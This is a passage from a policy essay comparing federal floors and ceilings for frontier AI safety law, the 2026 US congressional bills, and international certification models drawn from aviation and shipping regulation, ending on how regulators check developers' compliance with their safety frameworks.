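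Under a floor, somebody has to decide which state rules are stricter, and that can be difficult. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is plainly stricter than a 15-day one. But if federal law required a confidential report within 24 hours and a state required a public report within 72, complying with one rule would not satisfy the other, and a court would have to decide which protects people more. Beck's hourglass theorem can't rank such pairs.

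### Buzbee's argument that ceilings are different in kind

The American legal scholar William Buzbee argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that floors, which prevent too little regulation, and ceilings, which prevent too much, divide power differently. A floor displaces only part of the states' power and leaves other institutions free to require more, while a ceiling, which he calls a "unitary federal choice", makes one institution's decision final for everyone.

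If Congress sets a floor too low, any state can correct the error for its own residents, but if it sets a ceiling too low, only Congress or a federal agency can. A ceiling makes weak requirements harder to fix without making overly strict ones easier to fix, since states can't go below the federal requirement under either arrangement. Buzbee also expected ceilings to distort politics, because an industry that wins a weak ceiling in Washington no longer has to argue its case in any state capital.

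His argument assumes that a strict state mostly regulates itself, which is less true of frontier AI. A developer can't easily train a separate model for Illinois, so an audit there covers the model that everyone uses. Fewer than 4% of Americans live in Illinois, and the rest have no vote on its laws. Still, if the audit is cheap compared with the model, it puts little burden on other states, and they share the benefit if it finds a problem.

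### Minimum and maximum harmonisation

The European Union makes the same choice under different names. Under minimum harmonisation, a European law sets a requirement and member states may adopt stricter ones. For example, European law gives workers at least four weeks of paid leave a year, and France gives them five. Under maximum, or full, harmonisation, member states may not go further on the matters the law covers.

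The AI Act mostly prevents member states from setting stricter rules of their own (maximum harmonisation). According to its opening recital, they can't restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. France therefore probably couldn't copy the Illinois audit. But the Act lets member states give workers more protection when employers use AI and set stricter limits on police use of live facial recognition.

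This ceiling is less rigid than a fixed federal list of duties would be, because the AI Office can use its existing powers to respond to a new danger without waiting for new legislation. But if the office is too cautious to use those powers, a national government generally can't impose a stricter rule of its own.

### Whether meeting the minimum protects a company in court

Courts can also demand more than the minimum. In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that heard them took shelter. Neither the Hooper nor the Montrose had a working receiver, and their owner pointed out that hardly any tug company supplied receivers. But a receiver cost little and would have saved the barges, and in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the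 owner liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

The case concerns industry custom, so it applies most directly to an AI developer that defends skipping a test by saying that none of its competitors ran it either. Hand discussed legislation only briefly. A statute required some ships to carry radio transmitters so they could call for help, and he thought this irrelevant to whether a tug needed a receiver to hear weather reports. Likewise, a minimum standard written for one danger may be irrelevant to another.

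A developer has a better argument if it has met a legal requirement aimed at the danger in question. The argument, known as the regulatory compliance defence, is that lawmakers considered the danger and decided what precautions to require, so a jury shouldn't demand more in hindsight. American courts generally treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive evidence. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a company that obeys a statute can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have done more. Texas gives manufacturers more protection. If a product met a mandatory federal safety standard that covered the risk, the court presumes the manufacturer isn't liable. The victim can overcome that presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information.

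Federal law can also block a lawsuit entirely, sometimes even when the statute appears to preserve it. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because a 1987 Honda had no driver's airbag. Federal rules at the time deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the lawsuit conflicted with that policy. A clause in the statute preserved liability under common law, the law judges make through their decisions, but the majority held that it didn't save the claim. A federal AI law that let developers choose their own safeguards could block lawsuits in the same way.

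Making compliance a complete defence to liability would work badly for AI, at least while developers write their own frameworks. A company could promise very little, keep the promise, and then use its compliance to defeat claims from anyone its model injured. The company would also lose one of its main reasons to exceed the minimum. The case for some protection is strongest where a regulator has examined and approved a specific safeguard, because the company then has good reason to rely on that decision.

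European law comes close to this position. Under the European Union's new product liability rules, a company can escape liability if obeying the law caused the defect, as it would if the law forced a developer to install a faulty filter. A minimum standard rarely forces anyone to make a defective product, so merely meeting one is not enough to escape liability.

### The case for one national rule

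Supporters of a ceiling usually start with cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that preempting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. The group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

We can learn little about frontier safety rules from this estimate. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the association's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI, based on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and when the association published it in November 2025, only California had enacted a frontier safety law. The later laws in New York and Illinois follow California's closely enough that a developer can reuse much of its compliance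 work.

Conflicting duties are a better argument for a federal ceiling than merely different ones, though they are rarer. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. But suppose one state orders developers to publish their tests of whether their models help with pathogens, and another forbids it because terrorists might learn from the details. A developer couldn't obey both, because anything it published online for one state could be read in the other. A federal ceiling on that subject would resolve the conflict, but a federal floor wouldn't, since both states could say that their rule was more protective.

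There is also a democratic argument that national representatives should set the rules for building frontier models, because these models affect the whole country and its foreign relations. The White House took this view in a legislative framework in March 2026. It called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and wanted Congress to stop states from regulating it, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, and would still control zoning and their own use of AI.

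All of this supports national uniformity more strongly than it supports a low national standard. Congress could, for example, require the Illinois audit everywhere and bar states from adding to it. It could also remove some duplication without limiting what states may require. California's law already allows state officials to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own, provided the federal rule is about as strict or stricter.

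### The case for letting states go further

States can try ideas that Congress isn't ready to adopt. CSIS describes them as "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments could provide a blueprint for a federal law. For example, several years of audits in Illinois could show Congress whether auditors find enough serious problems to justify paying for audits nationwide.

State experiments with AI audits are less informative than the word "laboratory" implies. Economists can study a minimum wage by comparing employment on either side of a state border, but people in Illinois and Indiana use the same frontier models, so there is no unaudited state to compare. Researchers could still compare a developer before and after its first audit, and check whether the auditor found problems the company had missed.

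State rules also protect the public if Congress sets a weak minimum or never updates it. People who benefit from an outdated federal standard can keep it by blocking its replacement. If that standard is a ceiling, blocking the replacement also keeps every state from requiring more. If it is a floor, they would also have to keep defeating stricter bills in the states, where AI companies have sometimes lost. The computer industry association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it.

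The Clean Air Act offers a compromise between one national standard for car emissions and fifty state ones. It generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California can ask the federal government for a waiver to set stricter ones, and other states may then copy California's. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules. An AI law could similarly let one state set stricter rules for others to adopt. But this arrangement depends on the federal government granting waivers and leaving them in place. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked several of California's waivers, and the state sued.

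### The federal bills of 2026

Congress first considered limiting state AI laws without setting a federal minimum. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. Neither step created any duty for developers. The texts that followed in 2026 all addressed both whether to set a federal minimum and whether to limit state laws.

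| Text | What the federal minimum would require | What state law would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft, June | Transparency duties, protection for whistleblowers, and outside audits of large frontier developers twice a year | General laws, common-law claims, and rules that apply once a developer has released a model |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Published frameworks, model documentation, outside audits and incident reports, with duties depending on a developer's size | Rules outside the subjects of risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
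| Senate draft, September | A duty to design models to prevent catastrophe, and federal power to block unsafe ones | Unclear, but the draft would override state AI laws |
| FRONTIER Act, revised, November | Evaluation by outside organizations, and federal power to block dangerous models | Any state law more protective than the bill |
| SAFE AI Act, outline in November and draft in December | Government safety standards, government testing, incident reports and emergency powers | Stronger state laws |
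| MONITOR Act, December | Federal approval before a model's release | Stronger state laws |

#### June and July

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first text, a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, including smaller models whose developers had no audit duty under the draft. That duty covered only developers with more than $500 million in revenue and a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording could preempt all three state frontier laws. Trahan's office said the draft would also displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's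 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The line between development and release would have been hard to apply. The draft barred states from regulating development, which included a developer's decision about whether a model was safe enough to release, but let them regulate the distribution of a finished model. Illinois might have responded by forbidding anyone to offer an unaudited model to its residents, and a court would have had to decide whether that rule regulated distribution or, in effect, development.

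In return, the federal audit would have been stronger than the one in Illinois. Auditors would have judged whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, and a developer that failed to hire an auditor could have faced fines of up to $1 million for each day without one. But the draft defined adequate safeguards as those that made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. People in the AI dispute disagree about that comparison, and the draft would have left auditors to decide it.

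The draft preserved common-law claims against developers but sharply limited claims against their auditors. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and an auditor that had followed the federal rules could not be found to have committed such misconduct. These protections might have persuaded more firms to become auditors, but would have removed much of their financial reason to be thorough.

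Both the ceiling and the audit duty would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The expiry date partly addresses Buzbee's concern about outdated ceilings. If Congress couldn't agree on a replacement, the states would regain their powers, so companies that preferred a national rule would have a reason to negotiate.

LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress shouldn't pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the draft because it would have kept states from adopting even light transparency rules.

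The sponsors then narrowed the ceiling in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state without an audit requirement couldn't have added one. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the sponsors still promised a uniform national standard instead of a patchwork. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

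Some critics changed their minds. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, attributes Public Knowledge's new support to the narrower ceiling, which left states in charge of child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent auditing of frontier AI, also had concerns about the June draft but praised the new bill's narrower preemption and its audit provisions in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Both endorsements came through a sponsor's office, which had an interest in publicizing converts, but they suggest that some groups would accept a ceiling on a few subjects if the federal duties on those subjects were strong.

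#### September

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bargain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters account based on two Senate aides and two other people. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and the government could block certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators hadn't published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell how many.

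Days later, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for "a strong floor" that let states add their own rules. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition also warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Public Knowledge signed the letter too, so it still preferred a floor, although it was willing to support the July bill's limited ceiling.

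#### November and December

In July Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard". On 19 November she published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaced the ceiling with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast noted ten days later that she hadn't yet released the full text.

The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Republican, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. Maloy's support matters because a floor can appeal to Republicans who want to protect their states' powers, even if they aren't especially worried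 about AI.

A full discussion draft followed in early December, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with Trahan's revision and finds that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws. It considers the SAFE AI Act the strictest. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Regulators could also limit how fast a company's models improve, which goes well beyond what rival camps can easily accept. But most of the act's duties would start only after 18 months, and until then state laws would provide much of the enforceable protection.

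The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. If federal preemption put a ceiling on state safety rules, no state could supply the standards that Congress had left out.

#### What a floor costs in votes

Congress can also offer the industry a ceiling in exchange for its support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state laws cost a developer $8 million a year and a new federal law would cost $6 million, including $5 million for work the states already require. A ceiling that displaced the state laws would reduce the total to $6 million. A floor would leave the state laws in place and raise the total to $9 million, since the federal law would add only $1 million of new work. A developer that cared only about these costs would support the ceiling and oppose the floor, even though the federal duties were identical.

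The industry might still accept a federal floor if it also bound rivals that the state laws missed, or if it were strong enough that other states chose not to write their own laws. A weak floor would be less likely to prevent new state laws, since dissatisfied states would have more reason to act.

The revised FRONTIER Act seems to have lost some support this way. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, but that Obernolte hadn't formally joined the new version. A ceiling was becoming less politically valuable anyway, because Democrats had won control of the House from January 2027. The bills would have to start again in the new Congress. Trump had asked for a national standard in March but was opposing federal AI legislation by the autumn, so a bill might need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

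## How aviation and shipping rules reach countries that disagree

American and European laws can apply to a foreign developer that wants American or European customers, but they can't stop a company from training a dangerous model elsewhere. Aircraft and ships pose a similar problem. An airliner that one country failed to inspect can crash in another, and oil from a passing tanker can reach the beaches of a country where the ship never docks. Governments responded with international minimum standards that they can adopt without unanimous agreement. Some governments also restrict aircraft and ships from countries that ignore the standards.

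### Aviation standards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for matters such as pilot licences and aircraft maintenance. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created ICAO, a country must recognize another country's licences and airworthiness certificates if the rules behind them meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. Aircraft and pilots that do not meet the standards may need special permission to enter foreign airspace.

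Experts from governments and industry usually draft a new standard, and ICAO asks its members for comments. The draft then goes to the Council, 36 countries that the members elect every three years. The Council adopts the standard if two-thirds of its members, or 24 countries, vote for it. The standard takes effect for all 193 ICAO members some months later unless a majority of them, at least 97, register their disapproval.

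A country that can't or won't comply with an ICAO standard can stay in the organization and file a difference, which is a notice telling ICAO how its own rules depart from the international one. Members have 60 days to file when the Council amends a standard. The United States, for example, gives pilots air pressure settings in inches of mercury, while the international unit is the hectopascal. This does little harm as long as foreign pilots know about it. Over the high seas, where two sets of traffic rules could cause a collision, countries can't opt out of ICAO's rules of the air.

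The right to file a difference makes majority voting easier to accept, because a country that loses a vote can still keep its own rule. But for the same reason, a vote may not change anyone's behaviour. Under a similar AI agreement, a majority could set a two-week minimum for testing, and a country that objected could file a difference saying its own minimum was two days. Other governments would at least know to look more closely at that country's models.

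#### Audits and downgrades

Countries don't always report their differences, so ICAO has audited its members since 1999. Its auditors ask each national aviation authority several hundred questions, such as whether it has enough qualified inspectors and whether it follows up on the problems those inspectors find. A country's score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

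The Chicago Convention is more than eighty years old, but in recent years governments have met, on average, only about 70% of the points that auditors check. Accident investigation is among the weakest areas. The scores measure how well governments supervise aviation, so a country with a low score can still have a careful airline.

ICAO can publicize a serious safety concern about a country, but it can't ground the country's airlines. The United States can restrict them in its own market. Since 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. The FAA puts a government that fails in Category 2. That country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those carriers' flights under their own flight numbers.

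The FAA rated Mexico Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. During that time, Mexican airlines couldn't open new routes to the United States, while their American competitors could still expand in Mexico. Mexico amended its civil aviation law before the FAA restored its rating. A downgrade affects every airline in a country, so even the safe ones have a reason to press their government for better inspection.

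The threat of losing access is much weaker against a country that has already lost it. In 2022, after Western sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, Russia put leased foreign aircraft on its own register so that its airlines could keep flying them. The FAA moved Russia to Category 2 that April, but the downgrade took away almost no access because the United States had closed its airspace to Russian planes weeks earlier.

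### Tacit acceptance and port inspections

Older shipping treaties could change only after two-thirds of their members had formally accepted an amendment, and many governments never acted. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, but none came into force.

Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, amendments to the technical annexes enter into force on a set date unless enough countries object by a deadline, according to a report by the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping (IMO (2008)). Adopting an amendment takes two-thirds of the votes cast. One-third of the parties can then block it by objecting, as can a smaller group whose ships make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The procedure is called tacit acceptance because silence counts as consent.

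Tacit acceptance is much faster than ratification. Governments adopted MARPOL in 1973, but it came into force only in 1983, and its optional annex on sewage took until 2003. Amendments made through tacit acceptance in September 1984 and March 1992 each took 16 months, even though the second set required new oil tankers to have double hulls. Governments still had to ratify the original treaty, so tacit acceptance helps only once they have agreed to a treaty.

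A country that objects to a MARPOL amendment isn't bound by it, but its ships gain little from the objection. Other countries treat it as a non-member for the purposes of that amendment, and MARPOL requires them to treat ships from non-members no more favourably than their own.

Port states, the countries whose harbours a ship enters, do most of the enforcement. A ship gets its certificates from its flag state, the country where it is registered. Owners can choose their flag state, and some countries collect registration fees from ships they rarely inspect. Port states must accept a valid certificate unless they have "clear grounds" for believing that the ship or its equipment doesn't match it (U.S. Coast Guard, 1995). They can then detain the ship until it can sail without an unreasonable threat to the sea. Detention costs the owner money every day, even if the flag state disagrees with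 the rule.

### Why tanker owners obeyed one rule and ignored another

MARPOL also provides some of the best evidence on which international rules people obey. Tankers used to wash their tanks with sea water and fill some of them with ballast water for the return voyage, then pump the oily mixture into the sea. The treaty limited how much oil a tanker could discharge and required equipment that left less oily water to discharge. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, compares the two rules.

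| | Discharge limits | Required equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Discharge at most 1/15,000 of cargo capacity per voyage and 60 litres per mile, with no visible oil near coasts | Separate tanks for ballast water, a system for washing tanks with crude oil, or both, depending on the tanker's age |
| Cost | Careful operation could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage | Separate tanks cost $5 million per tanker, plus $1,500 per voyage |
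| Industry's view | Oil and shipping companies mostly supported it | Most shipping states objected |
| How to catch a violation | Spot the oil at sea, or find suspiciously clean tanks at the next loading port | Inspect the ship in any port, or while it is being built |
| Who can punish it | In many cases, only the flag state | The port state, which can also detain the ship |

The discharge limit was demanding, requiring an average tanker to keep more than 98% of its leftover oil on board. After a delivery, about 400 tons of oil clung to the tanks, or 0.4% of the cargo, which implies a cargo of 100,000 tons. The limit was 1/15,000 of capacity, so the tanker could discharge less than 7 tons.

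Companies favoured the discharge limits during negotiations, but many tankers ignored them at sea. Nearly all tanker owners, however, installed the equipment required by a separate rule. Both rules applied to the same countries in the same years, and owners had strong economic reasons to break both, so Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, attributes the difference in compliance to the design of the rules.

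One advantage of the equipment rule was that violations were easy to see. A captain could discharge oil at night, far from land, and even if a patrol plane spotted the slick, someone had to prove which ship had left it. But inspectors could check for a missing ballast tank whenever the ship was in port. The penalty was also more credible, because a port could detain the ship without waiting for the flag state to prosecute.

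Mitchell also found that the equipment rule was easier for governments to enforce, because surveyors already examined ships for certificates and checking for another piece of equipment took little extra work. The rule also prevented violations instead of punishing them afterwards. A captain could break a discharge limit by opening a valve, but an owner who wanted to break the equipment rule needed a shipyard to build an illegal tanker and a surveyor to approve it.

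The $17,000 in savings seems to contradict the claim that shipowners had strong reasons to cheat. The explanation is probably that shipowners often didn't own the oil they saved. Oil companies, which owned the cargo, liked the limit because it forced independent shipowners to conserve oil they would otherwise have thrown away.

Mitchell's comparison measures compliance, so it doesn't show how much cleaner the sea became. Equipment on one part of a ship also doesn't stop oil from another part. Researchers who studied slicks from bilge water, the oily waste that collects at the bottom of a ship, told the Rainforest Journalism Fund that they had found "persistent and widespread violations", few of which had led to sanctions.

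The tanker study supports AI duties that an inspector can check at a known place and time, such as installing secure storage for model weights. A general duty to prevent misuse is more like the discharge limit, because a developer could break it on any day and outsiders might never know. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can remove a ballast tank at sea, while a company can switch off a software filter after an inspection.

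The equipment rule also needed a powerful supporter. Shipping states accepted it largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, describes how the United States replaced Britain as the leading advocate of stricter rules, and had stronger preferences and far more power to influence others than Britain did.

### The stalled Net-Zero Framework

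American pressure worked in the opposite direction when IMO members tried to put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The Net-Zero Framework would limit ships' emissions per unit of energy used and charge ships that exceeded the limits. The proceeds would go to a fund whose uses would include helping developing countries clean up their fleets. In April 2025 governments approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Holding a vote caused unease in an organization that usually works by consensus. Riviera's *MEPC 83 outcomes on greenhouse gas, plastic and URN* quotes a tanker owners' association complaining that industry groups had been shut out of much of the discussion.

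Approval only sent the text to another session, where adoption would require a two-thirds majority. When that session met in October 2025, the United States threatened the framework's supporters with sanctions, visa restrictions and port fees. Governments then voted by 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. If the 49 that opposed the delay had voted for the framework and the other 57 had voted against it, the framework would have received 46% of the vote, far below two-thirds.

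Countries didn't reach agreement during the year. At a meeting in the spring of 2026, delegates spoke more than a hundred times on the framework, according to the *IMO MEPC 84 Meeting Summary* (2026) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. Supporters called the text a carefully negotiated compromise. Opponents warned about shipping costs, food and energy security, and fuels that weren't yet available in sufficient quantities. Liberia and others proposed alternatives.

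The adjourned session was due to resume on 4 December 2026 but did not. A working group had ended the previous week without a text, and several delegations had begun to argue that this part of MARPOL couldn't include mandatory payments, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported. The United States again led the opposition, along with Saudi Arabia and other oil producers. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from supporting states.

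The meeting ended with a three-page outline for a new package. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the closing session approved the outline, while the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, told delegates that it "is not agreed text". Both statements can be true because governments accepted the outline as a basis for negotiation and left several of its elements open.

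The outline is weaker than the original. It replaces two emissions targets with one, which would split into two at an unspecified date. It would also let companies that miss their target invest in clean shipping projects, which might earn them a return, instead of paying into the fund. Tonga objected that the paper was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session".

As of 5 December 2026, governments have not adopted the framework. They will meet again on 8 April 2027 to discuss the new text, and could adopt it that October, at the earliest session now planned for adoption. The rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Dominguez explained why no vote was held, saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate writing guidelines, certifying fuels and verifying compliance (Gao, 2026, *Global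 shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

Underdal's law in its strict form doesn't apply here, because opponents had no formal veto. They won a majority for delay after a powerful country had pressured others not to vote against it. Even if the amendment had been adopted, it might not have taken effect. The Maritime Executive reports that large flag states had joined the opposition, and under the tonnage rule a few of them could help block an amendment after its adoption.

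The procedure still works for other subjects. At the same spring meeting where they argued over the framework, governments adopted tighter limits on air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic, which will enter into force on 1 September 2027, again about 16 months after adoption. Those rules affect one region and resemble limits that ships already obey elsewhere, while the framework would make the whole industry pay for its emissions. An AI organization with the same voting rules could probably adopt a standard for incident reports more easily than a limit on the speed of AI development.

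Delay also hurts companies. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said its members urgently needed certainty before investing billions in ships that run on new fuels. The chamber wants a global measure to replace regional carbon charges, such as the European Union's. Regional charges may eventually help the framework, because they raise the industry's costs if countries fail to agree on a global measure.

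### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system for AI that borrows from aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify that a country's laws and regulators meet them. It wouldn't certify companies or models; each country would license and supervise its own developers, much as national aviation authorities supervise their countries' airlines.

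Suppose a country lets its developers release models without testing whether they could help someone make biological weapons, and the organization refuses to certify the country. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from that country. They could also stop selling it specialized chips and other inputs its developers need. Its developers would lose customers and computing power, and like Mexico's airlines, they would have a reason to ask for stricter regulation at home.

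Under an import ban, each certified country would be tempted to keep buying cheap uncertified AI while the others did the enforcing. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying would risk losing its own access to other certified countries' markets. Countries that wanted to escape the system would have to leave together, and the difficulty of organizing a joint exit would protect the ban.

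A simple calculation shows what determines whether a country joins. Let V be the value of its AI-related exports each year, s the share that certified countries buy, and C the yearly cost of meeting the standard. If certified countries would ban all those exports, and nobody else would buy them, the country gains from certification when

sV > C

Suppose a country has $10 billion in exports and joining would cost it $2 billion. It joins if certified countries buy more than 20% of its exports, because it would then lose more by staying out than by joining. It therefore stays out if the founders buy 15%, but joins if they buy 30%. Its joining enlarges the certified market, so the next country has more to lose by staying out. Trager and colleagues recommend considering starting with a small group, and by this reasoning the group needs large markets more than it needs many members. Withholding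 chips would add to the loss from staying out.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes enforcement through a ban on importing the most advanced chips, which would apply to countries without a certified system for regulating frontier AI. The chip supply chain is unusually concentrated. Belfield counts one to three companies at many of its stages, compared with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. The plan assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of computation. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed that need.

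#### Where certification could break

When the FAA excludes a country's airlines, Americans lose little, because other airlines fly to the United States. The leading AI developers, however, are mostly in the United States and China. If the organization refused to certify the United States, members would have to ban models that many of their own companies use. Few governments would do that, and the US government could retaliate, as it threatened to do over shipping emissions. The organization might therefore be strict with small countries and lenient with the United States and China.

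Rival blocs would weaken the threat further. A country that lost certified customers could sell to uncertified ones, which reduces the loss in the formula. China could also treat certification as an American attempt to hold it back. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, whether or not China regulates its developers, so withholding chips offers less leverage over China than over a country that can buy them freely. Russia's Category 2 rating offered less leverage for the same reason.

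Copying is harder to deal with because a model doesn't have to pass through an airport or harbour. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people in certified countries can download and run them without buying anything. Governments could stop large companies from using such a model, but they could hardly stop every individual. Customs officers would also struggle to detect indirect uses, since they couldn't tell from an imported car whether its engineers had used an uncertified model to design the brakes.

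The proposal covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because they expect military agreements to take longer, and they hope civilian rules will serve as a test. A government could still move a dangerous project into its defence ministry, where the certifiers would have no authority.

Jurisdictional certification also requires a group of important countries to agree on minimum standards before trade restrictions can put pressure on those that stay out. Trager and colleagues say it would apply "when sufficient international consensus exists on minimum regulatory standards". Agreement was easier in aviation because nobody benefits from a crash and airlines want to land abroad, whereas governments disagree about whether a more powerful AI model is a danger or a national asset.

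### International AI bodies in late 2026

No international body can currently set a minimum standard for frontier developers and enforce it. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every government can discuss civilian AI. Meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. A scientific panel of 40 experts assesses the evidence alongside the Dialogue, but neither can adopt binding rules. The United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralized global governance of AI.

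China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal focused on cooperation, shared standards and access to AI for developing countries. It didn't include a power to certify countries or penalize those that didn't meet the standards. If many countries followed the organization's standards while others followed American or European ones, countries could split into rival blocs, which would weaken certification.

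The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the countries that ratify it. It requires them to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harm by AI systems, but lets each country decide how to deal with private companies. It does not specify any tests that frontier developers must run.

Many countries also lack the national systems that an international organization would certify. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August, though the researchers warn against using their sample as a ranking. Most countries were relatively well prepared in their institutions and organization but weaker at testing AI and checking compliance. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents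 and sharing near misses. Even an agreed international standard on incident reports would therefore require new national systems in most of these countries.

The United States and China could do more than anyone else to create a common minimum standard. Their governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement placed a duty on AI developers. By September 2026, Trump was dismissing calls to work with China on AI safety.

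For now, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to an FAA downgrade, because the AI Office can restrict a foreign company's model or remove it from the European market. But the Office judges models one at a time, so a developer in a country with no AI rules can sell in Europe if its model complies. The Act therefore gives that country's government much less reason than a downgrade would to regulate the models its developers keep at home.

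## How compliance is checked

Any baseline, from a state law to a treaty, needs someone to check whether developers meet it. For most AI rules, this means examining a safety framework that the developer wrote. An examiner can check for compliance, meaning whether the developer follows the framework, or adequacy, meaning whether the framework is good enough.

Suppose a company promises to spend four weeks testing whether each new model could help someone make a pathogen, and to hold back any model that raises novices' success rate by half. An examiner needs the test logs, the results and a record of who approved the release to check compliance. The examiner can't use those records alone to judge whether the promise is adequate, which depends on whether four weeks is long enough, whether the test predicts real danger and whether a 50% increase is already too much. That judgment requires access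 to the model, including a version without safeguards, and the freedom to run tests the company didn't choose.

| | Does the developer follow its framework? | Is the framework adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| What the examiner compares the company with | Its own promises | The law, good practice elsewhere, or expert judgment |
| Evidence | Test logs, release checklists, records of decisions, staff interviews | The examiner's own tests, attacks on the safeguards, past incidents |
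| Access | Documents and staff, and proof that the tested model is the released one | All of that, plus the model without safeguards and sometimes its inner workings |
| How a dangerous company could pass | By promising very little | By doing well on weak tests |

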